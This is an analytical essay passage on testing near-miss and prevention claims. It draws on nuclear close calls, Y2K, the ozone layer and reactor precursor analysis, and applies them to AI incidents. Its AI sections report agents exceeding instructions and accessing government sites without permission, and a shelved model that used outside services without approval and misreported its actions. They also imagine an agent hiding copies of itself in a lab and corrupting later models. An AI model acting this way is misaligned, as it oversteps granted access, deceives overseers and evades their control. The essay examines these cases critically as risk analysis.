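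Some scholars think the tests are too strict. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, argues that even a far-fetched change can help to explain an event. For instance, a house would not have burned down in an atmosphere without oxygen, so the oxygen helps to explain the fire, although nobody could have removed it. This is a fair point about explanation, but a disaster wasn't close if it required a change that had almost no chance of happening.

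Lebow objects that the study of international relations has no well-established theories for a counterfactual to fit. If historians could use only proven laws, they would have to give up counterfactuals. Levy compromises by accepting more modest generalisations and other evidence, such as documents recording what leaders intended. This is sensible, but it leaves a large gap in nuclear history. No two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear weapons, so every account of what would follow the first explosion depends on guesswork.

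Both writers distrust long chains of events. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and develops a new style, which holds back romanticism and then nationalism, so that neither the world wars nor the Holocaust happens. If each of five steps has an even chance, the whole chain has about a 3% chance, the same as the five premises about AI at those odds. But Lebow points out that the improbability of one particular alternative doesn't make the actual outcome inevitable, because history could have gone many other ways. Someone who claims a near miss therefore has to say which group of routes to catastrophe she means and roughly how likely they are together, but she doesn't have to defend one exact route.

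### Backup barriers and backup causes

A counterfactual can pass all six tests and still mislead if its author doesn't follow the consequences far enough. Lebow uses the term "second-order counterfactuals" for later developments that could return history to its original course. With better weather or communications, the Spanish Armada might have landed an army in 1588, and that army would almost certainly have conquered England. But the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think England would soon have freed itself, because the next Spanish king was much less able and the empire was already overstretched.

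If the barrier that stopped a near miss had failed, a backup barrier might have stopped the sequence of events a minute or a month later. Stories that end with one person at a console preventing disaster usually omit these later barriers, and so make the event look closer to disaster than it was.

There may also be backup causes, which would have brought on the disaster even if this event had not. People often cite the Vietcong's 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that Pleikus were like streetcars, meaning that another would soon come along.

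Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tense month brings ten encounters at sea, each with a 1 in 50 chance of starting a war, independently of the others. Then:

risk over the month: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

risk with one encounter removed: 1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17

No single encounter had more than a 2 per cent chance of starting a war, and removing any one makes hardly any difference, but the month as a whole was very dangerous. If AI incidents are like this, it could be true that self-improving AI nearly ended human life over some period, even though no single incident came close to doing so.

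### The submarine B-59

Nuclear close calls are good cases for trying these tests, because governments later released some of the records and some of the people involved described what happened.

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October American ships and aircraft were hunting them, and that night one submarine, B-59, had to surface to recharge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. The National Security Archive (2022), an American research group that collects declassified documents, published a translation of his only public account. He recalled planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed up, the lights blinded him and he could not understand what was happening.

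Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave the Archive a fuller version in 2012. He said that Savitsky thought war had begun, and called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo, and B-59 slipped away the next day.

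The more famous story comes from Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio-intercept team. In his account, the critical moment came underwater, while American practice depth charges were exploding around the hull, and Savitsky changed his mind after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. Popular retellings often add a formal vote in which Arkhipov alone says no.

Orlov and Ketov were not on the tower, and neither were the two other officers from B-59 who later backed up the story. Arkhipov was there, but in his 1997 talk he avoided the subject of his role and used the word "nuclear" only when complaining about a newspaper headline. He admitted that the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, after which nobody on board would have asked whether the plane had fired at the submarine or around it. Because he resented the story and wanted to protect the navy's reputation,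 even this partial confirmation is valuable evidence. The commanders' draft report, written that December, does not mention the incident. The Archive takes this as a sign that they wanted to keep it secret, though they would also have left it out if there had been little to report. The Russian files on the operation are still closed.

In Ketov's account, a launch would have followed if the signalling officer had got out of the way a few seconds sooner. In Orlov's, it would have followed if the other officers had failed to calm Savitsky. Either could easily have happened. Documents that the National Security Archive (2012) published earlier describe extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns on the submarines, and these conditions made a bad decision more likely.

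After that change, the torpedo officer would still have had to obey, and the crew would have had to fire a weapon that worked. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) says that all four submarines had authority to launch without asking Moscow, but other accounts of their orders disagree. If the torpedo had destroyed American ships, Kennedy would have had to decide whether to attack Soviet territory. Neither he nor Khrushchev wanted a war, and they were one day away from a settlement. Kennedy might have attacked anyway, because his forces were on very high alert and his advisers would have been demanding a response, or he might have concluded that a captain out of contact with Moscow had panicked.

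The hunt gave several captains, not only Savitsky, the chance to start a disaster, because three of the four submarines had to surface while American forces were pursuing them. The draft report claims that a torpedo was fired at another of the three, B-36, and missed. If so, its captain had a better reason than Savitsky to think that war had begun, yet he did not use his nuclear torpedo. His restraint is some evidence that a captain under attack would usually hold back.

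If Ketov's account is roughly right, a nuclear explosion at sea nearly happened on 27 October. It is much less clear that nuclear war nearly happened, and the end of human life would have required still more to go wrong.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had picked up nothing. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The error came at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

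Petrov, or somebody else on duty in his place, could have reported that the attack was real. This is easy to imagine. Petrov pointed out that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, and he thought they might not have done what he did.

But a duty officer could not launch missiles. His report would have gone to his commanders, then to the general staff and finally to the country's leader, Yuri Andropov. Meanwhile the ground radars would have shown nothing, because there were no missiles. So a war would have required Soviet leaders to fire either before the radars could check the warning or after the radars had failed to confirm it.

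Historians disagree about how likely that was. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither country could ever have decided to use nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. A government has an obvious motive to say this about its own weapons. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became an expert on nuclear command, thought the Soviet leadership of 1983 was expecting an attack and ready to retaliate very quickly. Evidence of how Soviet commanders treated other alarms that came from satellites alone would settle the matter. Petrov probably saved them some frightening minutes if they routinely waited for the radars, but he may have done much more if they sometimes began preparing to launch.

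### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later, NATO staff practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war, in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence had spent more than two years looking for signs of a surprise attack, and such an exercise could have concealed one. Soviet commanders put some air units in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert in response.

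In the usual counterfactual, Perroots instead recommends a higher alert. American forces go on alert, Soviet leaders take this as proof that an attack is coming, and they strike first. The change in his advice is small, since many officers would have thought a higher alert the cautious choice, but each later step is doubtful. Within the few days before the exercise ended, Soviet leaders would have had to choose a war that would destroy their own country. They also had other sources of information. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing to attack.

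In this case even the original danger is in dispute. An American intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It thought the officers in charge had acted correctly, but on instinct and without proper guidance. Its report was secret until 2015. The historian Simon Miles, using eastern European archives, argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet-bloc intelligence knew it was watching an exercise and that there was no real scare. Gavin also doubts the alarming version of these years in *How Dangerous?* (2020), where he writes that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

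Tetlock and Belkin's sixth test is useful here. If Soviet leaders had expected an attack within days, historians would expect to find evidence of more than some readied aircraft, such as orders to the missile forces, submarines leaving port and officials moving to shelters. Without such evidence, Able Archer looks like the weakest of these three cases, though the evidence might still turn up, because many of the most important Soviet files are closed.

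### Luck or good judgement?

The best-known collection of such cases is *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute. It disputes the common view that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 proves that nuclear deterrence works, and concludes that the world was lucky and that individuals often saved it by their own decisions. A later Chatham House paper (2022) adds that there is much debate over which incidents were close calls at all.

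Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the 2014 report, has since tried to define luck more carefully. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he argues that people are too confident that governments can control nuclear crises. By luck he means, roughly, anything that prevented an explosion other than the controls that were supposed to prevent it. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he connects this with the limits of what anyone can know about nuclear war. By his definition, it was luck that the signalling officer obstructed the captain on B-59's stairway, because this was not a planned control.

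Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, reviewed several dozen alleged crises and technical incidents and found that most of the incidents were not very close to disaster. He also found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful and responsible.

Both sides accept many of the same facts but disagree about what they show. When an officer correctly ignores a false alarm, Lewis and colleagues conclude that the system failed and that everything then depended on one man. Tertrais counts the officer as part of the system and concludes that it worked, because armies put trained people in such posts to catch the mistakes that sensors make.

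One way to decide between them is to imagine a different officer on duty. If nearly anyone with the same training would have done the same, Tertrais is right to call it good judgement and not luck. If half of the officers with that training would have reported an attack, the world was lucky in who was on duty that night. The behaviour of the other submarine captains in 1962 is some evidence for Tertrais, and Petrov's opinion of his colleagues is weaker evidence for Lewis. But even if Tertrais is right about nearly all the cases, his rare exceptions could still justify the other side's fears, since one could start a war.

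The records are also incomplete. Bennett, a political scientist, writes that the known close calls are a biased sample because so much remains classified, and that the real number is presumably higher. The B-59 incident supports his view, since it stayed hidden for more than thirty years. He suggests that a better list would help set a minimum for the risk. But the list can do that only if the cases on it were close, and newly opened files sometimes make a famous case look less frightening, as Miles thinks they do for Able Archer.

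Tertrais and Gavin seem more convincing about nuclear war, since in each of these three cases several doubtful steps would have had to follow the supposed change before a war began. Lewis and Pelopidas are more convincing about single nuclear explosions. On the tower of B-59, a blocked stairway and one calm officer may have been the main things that prevented a nuclear explosion.

### What a claimant about AI would have to say

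Someone who says that a particular AI incident nearly ended human life should name the small thing that could have gone differently, describe what the system would have done next, and list the other barriers that would also have had to fail.

For the July attack on Hugging Face, a natural counterfactual is that the many agents that suddenly stopped on 12 July had kept running. With another day, they would probably have collected more credentials and done more damage, but their aims would have been just as narrow and they would have been just as dependent on people. To argue that the attack could have led to extinction, the claimant also has to assume large changes in the agents' aims and abilities, which different timing on 12 July would not have caused.

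An agent that hides is a harder case. Imagine that in 2028 an agent copies itself onto spare machines inside an AI laboratory and stays there for nine days, until an engineer finds it while checking an odd electricity bill. A newspaper reports that she saved the human race. The imagined change is clear if the newspaper means that she would otherwise have left the bill until the following month, and it requires few other changes, because busy people often put bills aside. The causal link is much harder to establish. The newspaper has to argue that in the extra weeks the agent would have corrupted the training of the laboratory's next model, that this model would have helped to hide it, and that later models would have gained enough physical power to do without people. Investigators would check the logs to see whether the agent had touched any training data or had only stored copies of itself.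 General knowledge supports the early steps, since human intruders sometimes stay hidden in company networks for months, but no experience supports the last ones. The early steps can also be tested by running a copy of the agent in a sealed replica of the laboratory. If the agent could have corrupted the next model unnoticed, the copy should sometimes manage to do so. Investigators would also have to look for other things that could have prevented the disaster or caused it anyway. A security audit due the following week might have found the agent, and another copy of the same model might have been hiding just as successfully in another laboratory. If the copy often succeeded in the replica and no audit was due, the newspaper could fairly say that the laboratory had nearly lost control of its next model. To say that the engineer saved the human race, it would still have to show that nobody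 would have caught the later models during the years they needed to build their own power stations and chip factories.

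## Disasters that were prevented

The newspaper that credits an engineer with saving the human race is making the prevention version of the claim, which is that catastrophe would have come if people had not acted. Critics often object that nobody could refute such a claim. If people act and nothing happens, a defender can say that the action worked, whether or not there was ever any danger.

An argument of this kind followed the year 2000 computer problem. Many people feared that date errors would make computers fail around the world on 1 January, but very few failed. According to The Canberra Times, supporters of the repair effort took the lack of breakdowns as evidence that the money had been well spent, while the economist John Quiggin called the effort a hugely costly and wasteful policy failure.

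One common mistake in these arguments is called the preparedness paradox. When preparation succeeds, little harm follows, and people conclude that they never needed to prepare. For example, a city vaccinates its residents against an outbreak, few of them fall ill, and they question whether they needed the vaccine. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a precaution with preventing harm that was never going to happen. A villager who rings a bell every evening to keep wolves away may believe that it works, even though there are no wolves in the country.

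A quiet outcome is weak evidence by itself, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that a danger is real. If it is real, preparation will prevent harm 95 per cent of the time. If it is imaginary, there will be no harm at all. After her town prepares and nothing happens, the probability that the danger was real is:

0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 0.49

She has hardly changed her mind. But suppose she looks instead at a town that did nothing, where a real danger would have caused harm nine times out of ten. If nothing happened there either, the probability is:

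0.10 / (0.10 + 1) ≈ 0.09

So the most useful evidence often comes from places that did not prepare.

### The ozone layer

Scientists can make an unusually strong case that an ozone disaster was prevented, even though they have no unprotected planet to compare with Earth.

Manufacturers once widely used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs threatened ozone, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreements, governments largely stopped the production of CFCs.

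Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody ever regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3 per cent a year. Their model let sunlight, chemistry and air movements affect one another. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

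Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed fairly steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. Rising air had cooled the region until reactions began there on the surfaces of tiny particles. The same type of reaction causes the real ozone hole over Antarctica.

This link to Antarctica is one reason to take the simulation seriously, because the mechanism is already at work there. Chemists have also measured the reactions in laboratories, and other scientists have tracked ozone and the chemicals that destroy it in the atmosphere. Researchers can test a model of this kind by running it with actual emissions and comparing the results with the atmospheric measurements.

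The figure for 2065 is less certain than the one for 2020, mainly because governments would probably not have let production grow for another 45 years if the world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020. The simulation shows what unlimited CFCs would do to the atmosphere, not what would have happened if the 1987 talks had failed. Diplomats would have had decades to try again, and the growing ozone hole would have strengthened their case. However, Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it did, so its success was not guaranteed.

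The agreements therefore prevented serious damage, but that does not mean the world came close to losing two-thirds of its ozone. Even in the simulated world of 2065, which had far more sunburn and skin cancer, humanity would not obviously have died out.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. In 1998, auditors in Britain checked 100,000 personal computers and found that a quarter could not handle the change of date.

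The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimates in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that Americans spent 100 billion dollars on the problem, including 8.5 billion spent by the federal government. The Conversation puts worldwide spending at about 300 billion dollars, and Quiggin puts it at up to 500 billion in *The Y2K scare* (2004).

Some of this money clearly did some good. Quiggin quotes an official American report which said that surveys before the date change found more than 70 per cent of companies had already had related glitches, almost all of which the public never noticed. When he wrote about the subject again 25 years after the event, in a post called *Y2K*, one reader replied that he had worked on laboratory software in the late 1990s. The reader said his team had found faults that would have affected companies testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland.

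The repairs did not prevent every failure. The Senate committee found no serious disruption anywhere, but it lists delayed payments from Medicare (the American health insurance programme for older people), double billing by some credit card companies, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange.

Places that prepared much less also had few failures, which is awkward for defenders of the spending. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and most of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but nothing much went wrong in any of them.

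Defenders have several replies. Newsday argues that many of these countries relied less on computers than the United States did. The Senate committee suggests that outsiders underestimated how much repair work was done in the last two months of 1999, when latecomers could copy methods that others had developed. Some organisations simply set their clocks back. Some countries also under-reported their problems. According to Deseret News, Robert Bennett, the senator who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about them. The committee noticed that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

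These replies explain why there were fewer failures abroad than experts expected, but they do much less to defend the predictions of collapse, because an official embarrassed enough to hide a late payroll still couldn't hide a national power cut.

The estimated risk had already fallen before midnight. The most frightening predictions involved chips built into lifts, power stations and other equipment, which could be fixed only by replacing them. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of these chips would fail. By the end of 1999, after more testing, the estimate was 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower.

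Quiggin adds that 1999 was a test. Many organisations' financial year 2000 began in 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35 per cent of all failures to occur before the new year, leaving about twice as many still to come. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system during 1999, Quiggin argues that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. Zero seems too confident, because one quiet year could have been partly luck, but the lack of reported failures was a good reason to stop expecting the end of civilisation.

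He thinks most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them, a policy called "fix on failure". He makes an exception for critical systems that depend on correct dates, and accepts that the programmers who repaired those did useful work. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the money was well spent. That is hard to settle because, as he points out, almost nobody has published a peer-reviewed evaluation.

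The evidence supports the claim that repairs prevented many ordinary failures, some of them expensive. A separate claim, that repairs prevented a general collapse, is much weaker because the evidence from Italy, Eastern Europe and the chip tests counts heavily against it. The critics are therefore wrong that nobody can refute a prevention claim.

### What makes a prevention claim testable

A person judging such a claim can ask four questions, based on what helped in these two cases:

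- Can anyone show how the harm would happen without simply assuming that it would? Chemists could do this for chlorine and ozone in a laboratory, and programmers could do it by setting a computer's clock forward.
- Did the harm occur anywhere that people did not act, or did it begin before they acted? The Antarctic ozone hole is a partial failure of this kind. Italy was a comparison group, though an imperfect one.
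- Did anyone say beforehand what would happen without action? Travel warnings about Italy turned out to be wrong, which is embarrassing but informative.
- Did the action measurably change something on the route to disaster? Governments can count the tonnes of CFCs that factories produce.

A near-miss claim can be credible without good answers to all four questions, but without a good answer to any of them, it is no more credible than the villager's claim about wolves.

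### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI held back its own work at least three times in the months after the July attack. In August, it stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks, Miranda (2026) reports in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*. According to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, the pause covered reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) in models meant for release. The company wanted to strengthen its security, isolation and monitoring. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra, which refuses the more advanced hacking tasks.

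Later that month OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*, OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether training has resumed.

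On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. It was better than earlier models at working through complex tasks without help. But according to An ninh Thủ đô's *OpenAI hoãn phát hành mô hình mới nhất*, it sometimes widened a task and used outside services without the user's approval. It also did not always describe its actions truthfully. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* cites a report that it was more deceptive than the previous version.

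| Decision | What it certainly prevented | What it may have prevented | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August training pause | Anything the halted training would have done in those two weeks | Another break-in like July's, if the new safeguards work | How often agents broke their limits before and after |
| September training pause | Anything the halted training would have done while it was stopped | Escapes by more capable models | Whether training resumed, with which safeguards, and what the agents did next |
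| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers' use of that version in October | Leaks, damaged files or break-ins through customers' accounts | How often the model exceeded its permissions, and how badly |

The mechanism is clearest for the shelved model, because OpenAI saw the bad behaviour in its own tests. Even a rare fault matters in a popular product. If, hypothetically, one task in 10,000 had led to an unauthorised action and customers had set the model 10 million tasks a day, there would have been 1,000 such actions daily. Some would probably have done harm, so shelving the model very likely prevented some harm.

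The claim that human life nearly ended is much harder to support. Shelving a model keeps it away from customers, but OpenAI never meant to release the model most responsible for the July attack, so a decision about release could not have prevented that attack. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* also reports that OpenAI plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, and that the September pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

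There was no industry-wide halt in August or September, so the companies that carried on are a rough comparison group for those that paused. None of them caused a catastrophe. OpenAI ended its own August pause after two weeks, and no catastrophe followed. Someone who believes the pauses prevented a disaster could reply that rival models were less dangerous, or that the new safeguards made the difference, much as defenders of the year 2000 repairs said that Italy had fewer computers. Either reply could be true, but it would need evidence, such as a test of the same models under the old safeguards.

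OpenAI explained what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra but does not appear to have published a forecast of what would have happened if the company had gone ahead. Companies could easily write such a forecast before their next pause, and outsiders could later check it against what rival systems did.

The effect of the pauses is also hard to measure. OpenAI stopped training again about five weeks after it announced the first pause, which suggests that the first had not solved the problem, although some of the incidents it disclosed in September may have happened earlier. The evidence supports the modest claim that the pauses prevented some unauthorised actions by AI agents, but there is almost no evidence that they saved humanity. AI depended on human workers, which would have prevented extinction whether or not OpenAI paused.

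### The burden of proof

A defender might answer that this is too much evidence to demand when every human life is at stake. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made a similar point about warnings in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was criticising a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms.

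Price draws on another philosopher, Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts accept freeing some guilty people to avoid convicting an innocent one. In each case, the burden of proof depends on which error is worse. Price thinks wrongly dismissing an existential risk is so much worse than wrongly worrying about it that the heavier burden falls on those who want to dismiss it.

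Economists would put the principle as a comparison of costs. If a precaution costs C and removes a chance p of a loss L, it is worth taking when:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If a precaution costs 10 billion dollars and the loss would be 100 trillion dollars, a chance of that loss greater than 1 in 10,000 is enough to justify the precaution. With a larger loss, a smaller chance would be enough.

Price suggests a risk of about 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the species. This is roughly the chance of a serious accident on a single commercial flight. With eight billion people alive, the limit amounts to 800 expected deaths. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so even this risk produces around three serious accidents a year. The limit therefore means little until somebody specifies whether it applies to each training run, each new model or each year of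 AI development.

The usual objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything, because anyone could stop any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks a man for his wallet and threatens to torture trillions of people by magic if he refuses. The man thinks the threat is almost certainly false, but if the threatened loss is large enough, even a tiny chance that it's real seems to oblige him to hand over the wallet.

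Price calls this a reasonable point. He replies that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the objection hardly applies to AI because the probabilities experts claim are far from tiny. This answers the mugger objection well enough, but it makes the argument depend heavily on whether those probabilities deserve trust, and Christiano says his own are subjective. The principle also does not always favour stopping, because a pause could increase the risk of catastrophe if a careful company pauses and a careless one overtakes it.

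There is still good reason to investigate warnings about AI and to pay for precautions before anyone can prove they are necessary. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reasoned similarly when it concluded that the consequences of inaction had been "too dire to justify a lesser effort". The committee may have been right, given what people knew in 1998, even though civilisation was never close to collapse.

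The precautionary principle lowers the amount of evidence needed to justify precautions, but a near-miss claim is about how probable the disaster was. Suppose an emergency room admits 100 people with chest pain, and five turn out to be having heart attacks. The doctors were right to admit all 100, but the other 95 did not nearly die of a heart attack.

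## Calculating risk from close calls

A hospital can work out how often chest pain means a heart attack because it sees thousands of patients with chest pain, some of whom are having one. Nobody can work out the risk of human extinction this way, because there are no past cases to count. Nuclear engineers had a milder version of this problem in the 1970s. Power reactors had hardly ever melted down, but their pumps, valves and power supplies often failed, and the engineers found a way to estimate the chance of a meltdown from these smaller failures.

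### Event trees

In 1978 a review committee told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study worrying events at real plants as carefully as it studied hypothetical accidents. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted the following March, and the NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor Program that summer. The program focuses on core damage, an accident in which the nuclear fuel overheats.

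The main tool is an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety function according to whether that function works. Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside electricity. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel stays hot and needs cooling water. The tree branches on whether the diesel generators start, then, if they don't, on whether the steam-driven pump works, and if that fails too, on whether the staff can restore power in time. Analysts give each branch a probability, based where possible on how often such equipment has failed. They multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in core damage, then add the results.

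To assess a real event, analysts keep the tree and change some of its probabilities. Anything that failed gets a failure probability of 1. The remaining safety functions keep their ordinary chance of failing, even if they worked during the event, so a generator that started is still given its usual chance of not starting. NRC (1999) describes this as mapping the failures seen in the event onto the accident sequences in a risk model.

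The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. When an event such as a power cut has begun, analysts calculate the conditional probability of catastrophe, which here is the chance that the event leads to core damage. When equipment was broken for a while but never needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period. The second calculation would count the risk taken by a drunk driver who got home safely on empty roads.

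In general, an event or fault counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. It is an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000. Most reported problems fall well below these levels. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and the first screening removed 141 of them. The NRC counted ten precursors for the year, including one for which the plant had not filed a report.

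### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found leaking nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. One came loose while they were repairing it. Leaking coolant had corroded a cavity in the steel around it. Over about 100 square centimetres, only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the reactor's water. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

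Later that year the plant's owner found two more faults. After a large leak, emergency pumps are supposed to draw the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building and send it back through the reactor. Loose coatings and other debris could have blocked the sump, and even small amounts of fibre in the water would have made the high-pressure pumps break down.

All three faults had existed together for at least a year, but no accident had begun. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) therefore calculated how much they had raised the chance of core damage over one year. The increase was 6 in 1,000, which made Davis-Besse a significant precursor.

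Most of that figure seems to come from a single path. The NRC put the chance of a large leak during the year at 0.03, the chance that debris would then block the sump at 0.2, and the chance that operators could not get round the blockage at 0.8:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

The NRC would have put the chance of a large leak in an ordinary year at 5 in a million. The corroded lid had made one 6,000 times as likely, so investigators need to consider faults together. When assessed separately, the sump and pump faults each carried a risk of a few in a million, because a plant with a sound lid would almost never have needed that equipment.

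The owner had tested the high-pressure pumps with debris in the water and they had failed, so the NRC's analysts treated their failure as certain in the leaks where it mattered. The lid was harder to assess because it had not burst, and nobody knew exactly how the cavity had grown. The NRC asked experts for their judgement, simulated many ways the corrosion could have gone, and counted how often the lid gave way. This is a sensible way to decide what to hold fixed and what to vary, but it depends heavily on the experts' judgement.

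The sump caused the most uncertainty. When the analysts varied its chance of failure, the final result ranged from about 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. They had a well-understood machine, full access to the site and almost three years to work, and their answer was still uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

It was also the chance of core damage only. Reactors in the United States stand inside containment buildings, which are designed to keep radioactive material in if the fuel melts. To estimate the chance of deaths outside the plant, analysts would have to extend the tree.

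### Barriers that fail together

Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail one time in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If two have already failed, the chance that the third fails is 0.1. Analysts would call an event with two failures a hundred times as dangerous as the average day.

Real barriers often share a weakness. Suppose that 5 per cent of the time some common cause, such as a fire or a bad instruction, defeats all three at once, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is now:

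0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

That is about 50 times the first figure, although each barrier on its own seems only slightly less reliable than before. The common cause accounts for nearly all the risk, so making each barrier ten times as reliable would barely reduce the risk if the common cause remained.

The common cause also changes how likely the third barrier is to fail once the first two have. The chance that the first two fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0595, and the chance that all three fail is about 0.051. Someone who sees two barriers fail and doesn't know why should expect the third to fail too, with a probability of 0.051 / 0.0595, or about 0.86. If they then learn that the two failures had separate causes, the probability drops back to 0.1. An investigator who knows only how many barriers failed cannot tell which case applies.

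The NRC's list of significant precursors includes several failures of this kind. In 1975, at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin, resin beads leaked from a water purifier and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps. The plant had three pumps so that one could take over if another failed, but they all drew on the same dirty water. NRC analysts put the chance of core damage at 3 in 100. Two years earlier, at Turkey Point in Florida, three pumps failed to start automatically because nobody had fitted the fuses in their starting circuits.

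Browns Ferry in Alabama has one of the highest figures on the list, 0.4. In March 1975 an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks there set fire to the seal around some cables. The fire disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, and the staff could no longer monitor the power of its core. They shut it down by hand and cooled it with pumps meant for other purposes. The reactor's many barriers were meant to be separate, but their cables ran through the same place.

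The same caution applies to the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's failures of isolation and monitoring were probably connected, so the next barrier inside the company may not have offered much protection.

### How much a count can tell

The NRC's first study covered 1969 to 1979. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports, identified 169 precursors and estimated that severe core damage happened 2.3 times per 1,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about every four years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16 times per 1,000 years of operation, about 14 times lower.

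The number of precursors per year had not fallen, but they had become less dangerous, partly because plants had added protection after Three Mile Island and partly because fewer of the failures were linked. The early figure was also rough, since the first models treated very different plants as nearly the same. Sattison warns against reading long-term trends into the programme's results, because the NRC kept changing its models and its rules for choosing events.

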